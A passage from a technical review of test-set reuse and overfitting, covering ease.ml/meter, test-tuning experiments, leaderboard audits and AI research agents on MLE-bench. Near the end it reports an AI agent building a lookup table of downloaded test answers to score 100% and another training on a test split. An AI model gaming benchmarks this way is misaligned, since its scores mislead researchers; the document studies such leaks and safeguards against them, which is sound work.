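A developer with the incremental meter can't tell that versions 3 and 5 had smaller gaps than the versions before them. In exchange, far fewer histories are possible. Hubis and colleagues count them by induction, but there is a shorter way. Take any history of up to T readings and fill the remaining places with a symbol for "not yet". The result is a list of T entries in non-decreasing order, with m + 1 possible values. Such a list is fixed by how often each value occurs, so there are C(m + T, m) of them, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Leaving out the empty history gives

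C(m + T, m) − 1

Two signals and two versions give five histories: 1, 2, 1-1, 1-2 and 2-2. Five signals and ten versions give 3,002, and the required test set shrinks to about 66,500 examples.

### Looser limits for larger gaps

If validation and test accuracy are 20 points apart, a developer has little reason to care whether the test score is accurate to within 1 point. Hubis and colleagues therefore let the limit on distributional overfitting vary with the signal. In their main example, the limit is 1 point for the first signal, 2 for the second and so on up to 5. This helps the regular meter little, which still needs about 100,000 examples. The incremental meter needs only about 38,000, the same number as for ten models developed without using test results.

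The saving is so large because the 1-point limit applies only while the incremental meter shows its first signal. Until the signal changes, there is only one possible history, so only T models have to meet that limit. The many other histories add almost nothing to the total, because a 2-point limit needs a quarter as many examples for the same number of models.

The drawback is that once any version has pushed the reading to signal 3, the tool guarantees only 3 points for every later version, however small that version's own gap. A team that buys 38,000 labels for a 1-point guarantee therefore has it only until the first noticeable gap.

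The table gives the required number of test examples for five signals, with δ at 0.01:

| Method | Limit on distributional overfitting | 10 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test set for each version | 1 point | 380,000 | 4.95 million |
| Regular meter | 1 point | 108,000 | 832,000 |
| Regular meter, looser limits | 1 to 5 points, by the version's own signal | 100,000 | 824,000 |
| Incremental meter | 1 point | 66,500 | 118,000 |
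| Incremental meter, looser limits | 1 to 5 points, by the worst signal so far | 38,000 | 49,500 |

The incremental meter's advantage is much larger over a long project, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of T while the regular meter's grows in proportion to T.

Whether a team can collect this many labels depends on the task. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019), which describes a related tool that returns pass or fail, assumes that an engineer can label an example in two seconds. At that rate, 108,000 labels take 60 hours. Labels that require a doctor's judgement would take far longer. Accepting a larger error reduces the number of labels the most. With ε at 5 points instead of 1, the regular meter needs only about 4,300 examples for ten versions and the incremental meter about 2,700.

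### Two development histories from SemEval

Hubis and colleagues illustrated the meter with two systems their group had built for SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions. Each system had gone through eight versions. The researchers worked out afterwards which signals the developers would have seen, with δ set to 0.1 and a 1-point limit on distributional overfitting. The regular meter would have shown the range of each version's gap, and the incremental meter would have shown the worst range so far.

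The first system detected emotions in short text dialogues. Its developers tried various word representations, including ELMo and GloVe, and some of the changes raised accuracy considerably while others lowered it. For eight versions with five signals, the 1-point guarantee requires about 80,000 test labels with the regular meter or 50,000 with the incremental one. The competition's final test set had 5,509 dialogues, according to Chatterjee, Narahari and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 3*, the organisers' description of the task. Solving the formula for ε instead of n shows what a set of that size can support:

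ε = √(ln(2 × count/δ) / (2n))

The result is about 3.8 points for the regular meter and 3.0 for the incremental meter. At 3.8 points, total overfitting could be as high as 8.8 points when the meter signals a gap of 0 to 5 points.

These figures assume that developers saw a signal after every version, which they didn't. Renggli and colleagues describe what appears to be the same series of models and note that the organisers released the test data only after the competition. The developers could not adapt to it, so the simpler bound for models chosen in advance applies. All eight test accuracies should therefore be within about 2.1 points of the population values, which makes them more reliable than they would have been if the developers had seen the meter's signals.

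Renggli and colleagues add that a developer would have wanted to keep the eighth version, although the seventh did better on the test set. A meter could easily miss such a reversal, because both gaps may fall into the same range. Even exact gaps would not show which version is better, since a strong model can have a larger gap than a weak one. The meter warns a team that its validation scores have become unreliable, but the team still needs another way to choose among versions.

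Rotsztejn, Hollenstein and Zhang (2018) describe the second system in *ETH-DS3Lab at SemEval-2018 Task 7*. It identified relations between concepts in scientific abstracts, such as one thing being part of another. Three features of their work fit the meter's assumptions badly.

The team had no separate validation set and used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and averages the scores over all five choices of the held-out part. The validation score therefore comes from five models, none of which is the one the team finally tests. Each of the five also learned from less data than the final model, which tends to lower the validation score and hide part of the gap.

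They also generated 61 more training examples by combining entities from the test data with text and labels from the training set, which raised their cross-validated score by 0.7 points. They used no test labels, but the model still depended on the test inputs. The count of histories assumes that developers learn about the test set only through the signals, so it doesn't cover this use of the test inputs.

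Rotsztejn and colleagues were optimizing macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall for each type of relation and then averages over the types, but Hubis and colleagues plotted accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality applies to accuracy, where each of the n examples contributes 1/n to the score. With macro-averaged F1, a single example of a relation type that had only six examples could account for up to 2.8% of the final score. A guarantee for F1 would require a different inequality and probably a larger test set.

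### Do several developers need fewer examples?

Hubis and colleagues claim that two developers who share the work can manage with a smaller test set than one developer working alone. In their scenario, the first developer submits T/2 versions, then the second continues from there and submits the other T/2, and the two don't communicate. Hubis and colleagues claim that the second developer can forget the first one's history because it is irrelevant to her work, so they count each developer's possible histories separately and add the counts. For ten versions and five signals, with looser limits for larger gaps, this gives 2 × 781 = 1,562 possible models instead of about 2.4 million.

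By their formula, the regular meter would then need about 63,000 examples instead of 100,000. They report 71,000, which is what the formula gives if each developer's count includes a signal for her starting model.

The argument fails if the second developer starts from a model that feedback has already shaped, because that model depends on the earlier signals even if she doesn't know them. With five signals, the first developer's fifth version could be any of 5⁴ = 625 different models, one for each sequence of four earlier signals. The second developer could submit 781 different models from each of these starting points, so the total is 781 + 625 × 781, or about 489,000. That requires about 92,000 examples, 8,000 fewer than for a single developer, because she doesn't know the signal for the fifth version. If she does know it, 100,000 examples are needed again.

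The incremental meter has a similar problem. Hubis and colleagues find that 38,000 examples are enough with either one or two developers. This is right if the second developer's meter continues from the first developer's last reading. If it restarts at signal 1, with a fresh 1-point guarantee, she could have inherited any of 70 different models, and about 56,000 examples are needed.

With the regular meter, the same 63,000 examples cover both developers if both start from a model that existed before anyone saw a signal and then work separately.

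### Does reverting a version save examples?

A developer who sees a bad signal often returns to the previous version and tries something else. Hubis and colleagues argue that this also reduces the number of possible models. They treat a reverted round as if it had never happened, except that the discarded version must still meet the limit. If the developer reverts the first three of ten versions, the count falls to 19,534, which is the count for a seven-round session plus the three discarded models. The regular meter would then need about 76,000 examples instead of 100,000. If she reverts all ten, it would need 38,000, the same as if she had received no feedback.

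This count is correct only if the developer decides beforehand which versions to revert and ignores their signals. In practice, she reverts a version because of its signal, and she still remembers the result after restoring the earlier code, so her next attempt will differ from the one that failed.

If she reverts only when she sees signal 5, each round still has five possible outcomes that lead to different next versions, so she needs just as many examples. If she reverts after any signal above 1 and ignores which one it was, each round has only two outcomes, so about 61,000 examples are enough, as with one-bit feedback. But a meter with only two signals would give the same saving without relying on her to ignore what she had seen. A team that wants a guarantee should therefore plan for the full number of examples, whether or not it expects to revert versions.

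### Limits in use

The guarantee assumes that the populations don't change during a session. If customers' behaviour shifts after the fourth version, the test set will still measure accuracy on the old population, so the meter may show a small gap while accuracy on current data falls. Hubis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

They also assume that a team can draw new examples whenever it needs them, which is often unrealistic in medicine or when detecting rare faults in physical systems. A hospital that sees 200 cases of a disease a year can't assemble a new test set of several thousand when the old one runs out. It could plan fewer versions or accept a larger error, but with 200 cases even a single evaluation has a tolerance of about 11.5 points at δ = 0.01.

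The tool gives no advice on what to do after a signal. A new validation set helps only if the gap comes from overfitting. Knowing the gap's direction and its exact change since the first version would help a team find the cause, but the meter shows neither. The labelers can inspect individual test results, but anything they tell developers is additional feedback that the guarantee doesn't cover.

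The incremental meter is less useful after a team replaces its validation set. If the reading has already reached signal 3, it stays there, so developers can't see whether the new validation data has closed the gap, and they get no warning of renewed overfitting until the gap exceeds its previous worst range. Resetting the meter would solve this, but it would also allow more histories and so require more test examples. The regular meter doesn't have this problem, which may justify its larger test set for a team that expects to replace its validation set more than once.

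### Later use and related methods

Few people outside the group that built the meter seem to have used it. Slides for the 2019 talk on *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* list it as an ongoing project, with a release planned for that summer. Renggli, Hubis and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it alongside the pass-or-fail tool at a database conference, in *Ease.ml/ci and Ease.ml/meter in Action*.

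By 2021 the group was relying on the pass-or-fail tool. *Ease.ML* (Aguilar, Dao and colleagues) describes an eight-step process for developing and maintaining models. The pass-or-fail tool manages the test set in this process, and the meter is not a component. The last step, recommending what to do about a deployed model's errors, had no tool. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) also relies on the pass-or-fail tool to address overfitting to the validation or test set. In July 2026 the project's GitHub page, easeml, listed six public repositories, none of them for the meter.

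Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) address the same underlying problem in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. Their setting is medical software, where the US Food and Drug Administration wants to let manufacturers update their models without compromising safety. They note that existing methods with guarantees need "immensely large datasets". Their procedure tests each new version and reveals only whether it has been approved, so T versions give 2^T − 1 possible tests.

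A plain union bound divides the permitted failure probability equally among all of these tests, including those for histories that will almost certainly never occur. Feng and colleagues let the developer assign larger shares to the likelier histories before testing begins. When a version passes, its share goes to later tests. Two other variants take into account that successive versions make many of the same mistakes. In their experiments, the procedures controlled the rate of wrongly approved versions and approved substantially more of the good ones than earlier methods did.

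Unequal shares of δ would help the meter too. Suppose a team using a regular meter with five signals reserves half of δ for the history in which every signal is the lowest, and spreads the other half over the remaining histories. For ten versions with δ at 0.01, about 41,500 test examples would then guarantee a limit of 1 point as long as every gap stays in the lowest range, and about 1.6 points after that. With equal shares, the same test set would give a limit of about 1.55 points throughout.

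## Controlled experiments: tuning on the validation set and on the test set

Ease.ml/meter hides test scores so that developers can't tune their models to the test set. Several groups of researchers have found that tuning on the test set can inflate reported scores and change which model ranks first. In the largest experiment, it inflated every model's average score, but it hardly changed the ranking when the researchers tuned all the models the same way.

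### Two selection rules, one pool of models

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. MNIST-1D contains short signals modelled on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. The other three come from GLUE, a collection of language tests. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. On each benchmark the researchers tested eight architectures, and for each architecture they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

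1. Draw a training set at random from the pool of examples, and divide the unused examples at random into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random. These include the random seed that fixes the network's initial weights.
3. Train one model with each setting and score it on both sets.
4. Pick the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy, and compare the test accuracies of these two picks.

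The inflation is the test accuracy of the model picked on the test set minus the test accuracy of the model picked on the validation set. Both models come from the same 30 trained models and the same split, so only the choice of selection set can cause a difference. Two separate searches would have made the comparison noisier, because they could also have differed by chance in the split, the settings and the training.

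The average inflation also equals the average gap between validation and test accuracy that a team would see after picking the best of 30 models by validation accuracy. This is because the validation and test sets are random halves of the same leftover examples, so the test-tuned pick scores as high on the test set, on average, as the validation-tuned pick scores on the validation set.

### How much the scores rose

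| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Range over the eight architectures | Both rules picked the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 points | 1.26 to 2.81 | not given |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 points | 0.72 to 1.56 | 40% of runs |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 points | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12% of runs |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 points | 0.20 to 0.85 | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48% of runs |

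Inflation was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest. The simple formula for selection optimism, which assumes that all 30 models are equally good and make independent errors, predicts that the best test score is about 4.2 points too high on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Measured inflation was between a quarter and a half of the predicted value on all five benchmarks, probably because the models shared many mistakes and differed in real quality.

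Tuning on a test set is also much less harmful than training on it. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test examples, the best models reached 98.9–100% accuracy. Test-tuning covered at most 9.6% of the distance from the validation-tuned accuracy to that level. It also did more than pick a lucky random seed, since the seed accounted for only 16–28% of the total importance of the tuned hyperparameters.

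To check whether the extra accuracy was real, the researchers tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newly collected images. The test-tuned models averaged 86.12% and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%. With so few images, the comparison can't reliably detect an advantage of 0.12 points, but there is no sign that it carried over. It also seems that test-tuning didn't pick worse models, which makes sense because the validation and test sets were equally large and equally informative about model quality. A team that tunes on the test set in this way mainly loses an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

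Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because, for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, it was less than one standard deviation of the validation-tuned test accuracy across runs.

I think this comparison makes the inflation look less harmful than it is. Each run used a new test set, which probably caused much of the variation. For example, the language model RoBERTa had a standard deviation of 1.88 points on RTE, and drawing 509 new test examples would by itself produce about 1.95 points. On a public benchmark, all models are tested on the same examples, so much of this noise cancels when we compare them, but the inflation of a single test-tuned model does not.

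### When the order of models changes

Suppose model A's test accuracy is 1 point higher than model B's when developers tune both on the validation set, and tuning on the test set instead would add 1.5 points to either score. If only B's developers tune on the test set, B leads by half a point, but if both teams do, A keeps its 1-point lead. In general, when both teams tune on the test set, B overtakes A only if B's gain exceeds A's by more than A's original lead.

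Fregonara and colleagues compared one architecture tuned on the test set with seven tuned on the validation set. The test-tuned architecture overtook at least one competitor in 18 of 40 cases. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, tuning on the test set would have moved the second-best architecture into first place.

When the researchers tuned all eight architectures on the test set, the average ranking stayed the same on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and on CoLA, two adjacent architectures swapped places. The top architecture did not change on any benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, because even unfair tuning changed the rank of only one of the eight architectures there.

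The inflation varied by architecture, and whether it changed the ranking depended on how far apart the scores were. DistilBERT, a small language model, gained 2.81 points on RTE, more than any other model, but stayed last because it had been almost 6 points behind the next one. On CoLA it trailed XLNet by only 0.14 points and gained about half a point more than XLNet, so it moved ahead.

These rankings are averages over 30 runs, whereas a leaderboard usually has one fixed test set. Within a single run, tuning all architectures on the test set instead of the validation set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. More pairs, 2.5 to 7.2, changed order between two ordinary validation-tuned runs.

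Every architecture also got the same number of trials, which is rarely true of competing teams. If inflation grows in proportion to m(N), a team that tries 1,000 settings will have about 1.6 times as much as a team that tries 30. On RTE, the inflation would be 2.9 points instead of 1.8. XLNet, ALBERT and BERT were within 0.7 points of each other on that task, so the extra trials could easily change their order.

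*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) also shows that a biased procedure can favour one method even when researchers apply it to all of them. The paper examined a common procedure that tuned hyperparameters on five splits of a dataset and reused the median values on all its splits, so some test examples had already influenced the settings. On five of 13 benchmarks, the procedure favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than a Gaussian process classifier. On a heart-disease dataset, it lowered the error rate by 1.0 points for kernel ridge regression and 0.3 points for the Gaussian process classifier. Reuse of test examples was only part of the cause, because taking the median also made the settings more reliable.

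### One test-tuned entry on a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards usually don't show whether all teams tuned their models in the same way. *Therapeutics Data Commons* (2021) introduced 22 leaderboards for predicting a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET). Their test sets are public, so anyone can tune on them.

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, deliberately tuned models on the test set to compare them with models tuned on the training data. They built both versions from boosted decision trees, first choosing molecular features and then tuning the hyperparameters. They made these choices by cross-validation on the training data for the first version, and used the test data instead for the overfitted version. The cross-validated models reached the top three on two of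 the 22 leaderboards, while the overfitted models reached the top three on ten and came first on five of those.

Both counts use the best rank among the basic model, the model after feature selection and the model after hyperparameter tuning. Choosing among these three by test rank is itself a mild form of tuning on the test set, so the count for models tuned on the validation set may be slightly too high.

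The table shows five of the leaderboards. AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and a perfect score is 1. The dataset sizes are from *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026). About a fifth of each dataset is the test set.

| Property | Molecules | Honest score and rank | Overfitted score and rank |
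|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (AUROC) | 475 | 0.860, 16th | 0.942, 2nd |
| Oral bioavailability (AUROC) | 640 | 0.674, 21st | 0.715, 21st |
| Broken down by the enzyme CYP2D6 (AUPRC) | 667 | 0.684, 10th | 0.757, 1st |
| Crosses the blood-brain barrier (AUROC) | 2,050 | 0.923, 2nd | 0.938, 1st |
| Inhibits the enzyme CYP2C9 (AUPRC) | 12,092 | 0.792, 5th | 0.792, 5th |

The liver-injury test set has only about 95 molecules, so tuning on it could raise the score a lot. Tuning on the roughly 2,400 test molecules for CYP2C9 inhibition did not improve the score. On four leaderboards, models tuned on the test set scored no better than models tuned on the validation set, and three of those four had datasets of more than 4,000 molecules.

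Rank also depends on how close the competitors' scores are. The model's bioavailability score rose by 0.04, but its rank did not improve. On the leaderboard for Ames tests, which check whether a substance causes mutations, a rise of 0.03 moved the model from tenth to first.

The audit also found two cases that look accidental, both submitted by the same developer. The tuning code for these models, GradientBoost and XGBoost, called the wrong function and split the full dataset again at random, so some test molecules ended up in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, GradientBoost fell from first to third on its leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth.

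Tuning on the test set probably doesn't explain all of the strongest entries. The MapLight model, which uses the same molecular features for every property, was in the top three on 17 leaderboards, while the deliberately overfitted models were in the top three on ten. Koleiev and colleagues conclude that such consistent leaders are probably better models.

### Overtuning: when more tuning gives a worse model

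Tuning can lead a team to choose a worse model, which matters more than an inflated validation score on a model that is still the best one found. Cawley and Talbot showed this by tuning classifiers on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The average validation error fell throughout tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this effect a formal definition. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. Put in terms of accuracy, their definitions are:

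overtuning = highest population accuracy of any incumbent so far − population accuracy of the current incumbent

relative overtuning = overtuning / (highest population accuracy of any incumbent so far − population accuracy of the first setting)

Suppose the first setting gives a model with 80% accuracy, a later incumbent reaches 85%, and the final one has 84%. Overtuning is 1 point, and relative overtuning is 0.2 because the search lost a fifth of its best gain. If the final incumbent had 79%, relative overtuning would be 1.2. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe because the final model is less accurate than the first.

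Overtuning can't occur if validation accuracy equals population accuracy for every incumbent, but a large gap between the two doesn't prove that it has occurred. In one example, restated here as accuracies, validation accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while population accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. The gap widens from 10 points to 15, even though the second model is better.

To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, using separate test sets to estimate population performance. The runs used random search or fixed grids of settings. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, another 10% or so lost less than a tenth of their best gain, and 10% showed severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

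These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved on the starting point by at least 0.1 percentage points of test accuracy. In some of those runs, tuning may have replaced a good first setting with a worse one, so severe cases could be more common than 10%. But some of the severe cases are trivial, because if a run's best gain was 0.2 points, losing 0.3 points is enough to count as severe.

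The researchers used one collection of 14,400 random searches, each trying 500 settings on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, to estimate what makes overtuning more likely. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation set with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds by almost 40%. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

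In one case from the same collection, a larger gap went with better choices. Some searches drew a new random split for every setting instead of scoring all settings on the same validation examples. With a single validation set per setting and AUROC as the measure, this widened the final gap by about 0.055, but it also reduced overtuning, and the chosen settings came closer to the best test performance among those tried. New splits give some settings an easy validation set, which inflates the best validation score, but they also prevent the quirks of any one validation set from affecting every comparison.

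### How far the results extend

Fregonara and colleagues used random search, drawing all 30 settings independently, so no score could influence a later setting. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of choosing the best score, without adaptive reuse. They repeated it for one MNIST-1D network with 100 settings and 10,000 test examples, and the inflation was again small compared with the variation between runs. This experiment also used random search, so it didn't test adaptive reuse either.

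The evidence on adaptive search is mixed. Schneider and colleagues examined two Bayesian optimisers, programs that use earlier scores to decide which setting to try next. The optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn on 64 datasets, in which Bayesian optimisation produced larger gaps than random search. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap caused by picking the best score, but the part caused by adapting to earlier scores sometimes persisted.

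Even these optimisers only choose among settings that somebody has listed in advance. Human developers can also read the misclassified examples, invent new features and borrow ideas from other teams that have used the same test set. Experiments with 30 random trials or a few hundred automated ones can't measure how much years of such work inflate test accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 experiment couldn't detect this older inflation, however large. Researchers had spent years comparing architectures on the official CIFAR-10 test images before Fregonara and colleagues picked eight of those architectures. Fregonara and colleagues then pooled the official training and test images and split them at random, so any advantage the architectures had gained from earlier test scores would raise validation and test accuracy equally and cancel out of the measured inflation.

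## Records of AI research agents: validation and test scores over long searches

An AI research agent is a language model that writes training code, runs it, reads the results and rewrites the code, often for hours or days. Unlike the optimisers in the tuning experiments, it can try things that nobody listed in advance, such as a new architecture or a combination of two earlier models. Its searches are therefore closer to how people develop models and involve much more adaptive reuse.

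Agents also leave more complete records than people do, because the software around them can save every version along with its validation score. Human teams rarely keep all their failed attempts. Researchers can compute a test score for each saved version without showing it to the agent, and so track the gap between validation and test scores through the whole search. They can also restart an agent with no memory of its previous run and change one thing, such as the feedback it receives.

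### Rising validation scores on Kaggle tasks

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions. Each agent had one GPU and 24 hours. It drafted some solutions, then repeatedly picked one and asked a language model to improve or repair it. The agent's own code calculated the validation score, normally by five-fold cross-validation, and a language model extracted the score from its output. When time ran out, the agent submitted the version with the highest validation score. The main measure was the medal rate, the share of runs whose test score would have won a Kaggle medal.

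The four agents differed in how they chose which version to work on. Two were greedy, meaning they normally built on the best version so far. One was AIDE, the strongest earlier system, and the other used improved instructions for the language model. The third used Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to versions that look weaker. The fourth was evolutionary and sometimes combined two versions.

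Toledo and colleagues compared AIDE's actual medal rate with the rate calculated from its validation scores. Over 24 hours the validation-based rate kept rising, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly. They also ran three of the agents for 90 hours, ten times per task. AIDE stopped improving, the tree-search agent began to get worse after about 50 hours, and the improved greedy agent peaked at a medal rate of about 53% before declining. Their validation results kept climbing. This looks like the overtuning that Schneider and colleagues found in hyperparameter searches.

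To measure how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores, the researchers reran the comparison using test scores. When the agents used test scores for both the search and the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for the evolutionary agent, 15 for the improved greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE. When they searched with validation scores and used test scores only for the final choice, the gain was still 9 to 13 points according to the paper's conclusion, or 9 to 11.6 according to its results section. This was as good as using test scores throughout for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, and it recovered more than 60% of the full gain for the greedy agents.

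So the searches had usually found versions with better test scores than the one they submitted. Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but selection optimism would also raise the test score of the oracle's choice. With 100 equally good versions, independent errors and a standard error of 0.5 points, it would add about 1.25 points. That could be enough for a medal where many Kaggle teams have nearly the same score. A better rule for the final choice could therefore have gained at most the 9 to 13 points in these runs, and the loss from overfitting was probably smaller.

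Validation scores were still useful. Taking the three versions with the best validation scores and counting only the best test score among them improved results by about 10%, and worked better than taking three random versions. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) tested ways to choose between candidate solutions in AIRA-dojo, the framework Toledo's group had built. Agents reached a normalised score of 0.684 without guidance, 0.748 with an oracle that had access to validation results, and 0.759 with one that had access to test results. This also suggests that validation scores are nearly as good as test scores for guiding a search.

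### What happened when the agents stopped scoring themselves

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, proposed a different explanation for the decline. Their group at Meta included several of the same researchers. They suspected that the agents' scoring was unreliable, and that long searches were selecting versions whose scores were wrong. They built a new agent, AIRA2, with four safeguards:

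1. A fixed random split gave 80% of the labelled data to training, 10% to the search and 10% to the final choice. Every version used the same split.
2. The agent could not see the labels in either 10% portion.
3. Separate software scored each version, so the agent never calculated or reported its own score.
4. Scores on one portion guided the search, and scores on the other decided which version to submit.

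The researchers ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench tasks for 72 hours with eight GPUs, three times per task. They then repeated the experiment with agents that chose their own splits and reported their own scores, as in the earlier work. The measure was percentile rank, the agent's position among the competition's entries, where 100 is first place. The averages were:

| Scoring method | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
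|---|---|---|---|
| Agents scored themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| All four safeguards | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. The gains are large in both the paper's text and its table, but the figures differ. The text gives 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, while the table implies 15.0 and 19.7.

With the safeguards, performance kept improving for the full 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that without them it peaked early and then declined, as before. But the decline between 24 and 72 hours was half a point, far less than the standard error, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. These figures are better evidence that the search stopped making progress than that it made performance worse.

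Most of the safeguards' benefit also appeared early, with a gain of 16.5 points after three hours and only about 3 points more after 72. If the main problem had been slow overfitting to the validation data, the difference should have started small and grown. A large early difference fits bad scoring better, although eight GPUs can produce many versions in three hours, so overfitting could also have happened early.

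### Scoring noise or overfitting

Overfitting and noisy scoring both predict that the winning version's validation score will be too high. With overfitting, the search fits the quirks of particular examples, and new examples would fix the problem. With noisy scoring, some versions get high scores because their split was easy or their scoring code was wrong. New examples would help little, because the next version could benefit just as much from an easy split or a scoring error.

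One agent wrote a scoring bug that produced a perfect score whatever its model predicted. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0. A search that selects versions by this score will keep the faulty one as its best, because no later version can beat it. Longer searches have more chances to produce such a bug, so the validation score can rise with time even if no version has adapted to the data.

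To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the safeguards in place and compared choosing the final version by its score on the data used for the search with choosing it by its score on a portion the search had not used. The two methods gave similar results. If the search had adapted strongly to its own data, later versions would have had inflated scores there, and the unused portion should have led to better choices. With either method, test performance rose steadily and stayed within about 4 percentile-rank points of an oracle that picked by test score. They conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the data.

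This is good evidence that overfitting did little harm in these runs, but it doesn't rule out overfitting, because validation accuracy can exceed test accuracy by a growing margin while both rise. The comparison also covers only the choice of the final version. The agent used scores on the search data to choose which versions to develop further, and selecting the final version on an untouched portion can't recover better versions that the agent never built. The researchers expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing time.

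It is also unclear which of the four safeguards mattered, because the comparison removed them all at once. The similar results for the two final choices suggest that separate selection data contributed little. Fixed splits allow paired comparisons, which should be more precise, but Schneider and colleagues found less overtuning in one collection of tuning runs when every setting got a new random split. Their software scored all settings in the same way, while the agents on MLE-bench wrote their own scoring code. Outside scoring may therefore be the most important safeguard, but confirming this would require an experiment that removed the safeguards one at a time.

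Hidden labels protect a test set only if the agent can't find the answers elsewhere. The same researchers ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of these. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table from test questions to answers, and scored 100%, compared with a best published score of 78%. On a pronoun task, it trained on a public "validation" split that AIRS-Bench used as its test set. As with other contamination, the gap between validation and test scores would not have revealed these leaks.

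### Small gaps when agents see only scores

Bertran and colleagues studied overfitting more directly, because they could compare validation and test scores for every improvement an agent made. They gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, including census data, sentiment analysis, image classification, language modelling and image generation. The validation and test sets were the same size, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples each, or 5 million tokens each for language modelling. An agent could submit a model and see its validation score, but not the validation examples. The instructions were neutral and asked for a range of approaches.

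The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds. On all eight tasks, validation and test performance rose together, with no sign of a growing gap. The setup had three of AIRA2's safeguards (fixed data, hidden labels and outside scoring) but used the same validation set to guide the search and make the final choice. The result therefore supports the view that a separate selection set adds little when the other three safeguards are in place and the validation set is large. Smaller validation sets, as in many Kaggle tasks, might have given larger gaps.

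In a second experiment, the agents got even less feedback. They learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, as in a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, they did as well on the test data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents were probably choosing between approaches that differed enough for one bit to show which was better.

One-bit feedback also allows a guarantee that doesn't depend on the test set. The researchers fixed a maximum of 50 submissions and seven improvements in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the model that makes the j-th improvement depends only on which of the other 49 submissions produced improvements 2 through j. For the seventh improvement, there are C(49, 6) possibilities, or about 14 million. With 5,000 validation examples and a 5% failure probability for the whole run, split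 equally among the seven improvements, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between validation accuracy and expected accuracy on new data to 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

A tighter inequality for classification reduced the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points, well within the limits. Sampling noise gives the gap for the final models a standard error of only about 0.2 to 0.5 points. If the 1.9-point gap belongs to a final model, noise alone is unlikely to explain it, so there may have been mild overfitting on that task.

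### Can a fresh agent reproduce the result?

Arora and Zhang had argued that a model is unlikely to have overfit if a short description is enough to rebuild it. Bertran and colleagues turned this into a practical check:

1. One agent, the explorer, develops a model using validation feedback.
2. A second agent reads the explorer's code and logs and describes the approach within a fixed number of tokens. Other agents check the description for missing or ambiguous details.
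3. A third agent, the reproducer, receives only the description and the training data. It trains a new model without seeing the explorer's code, its logs or any validation results.
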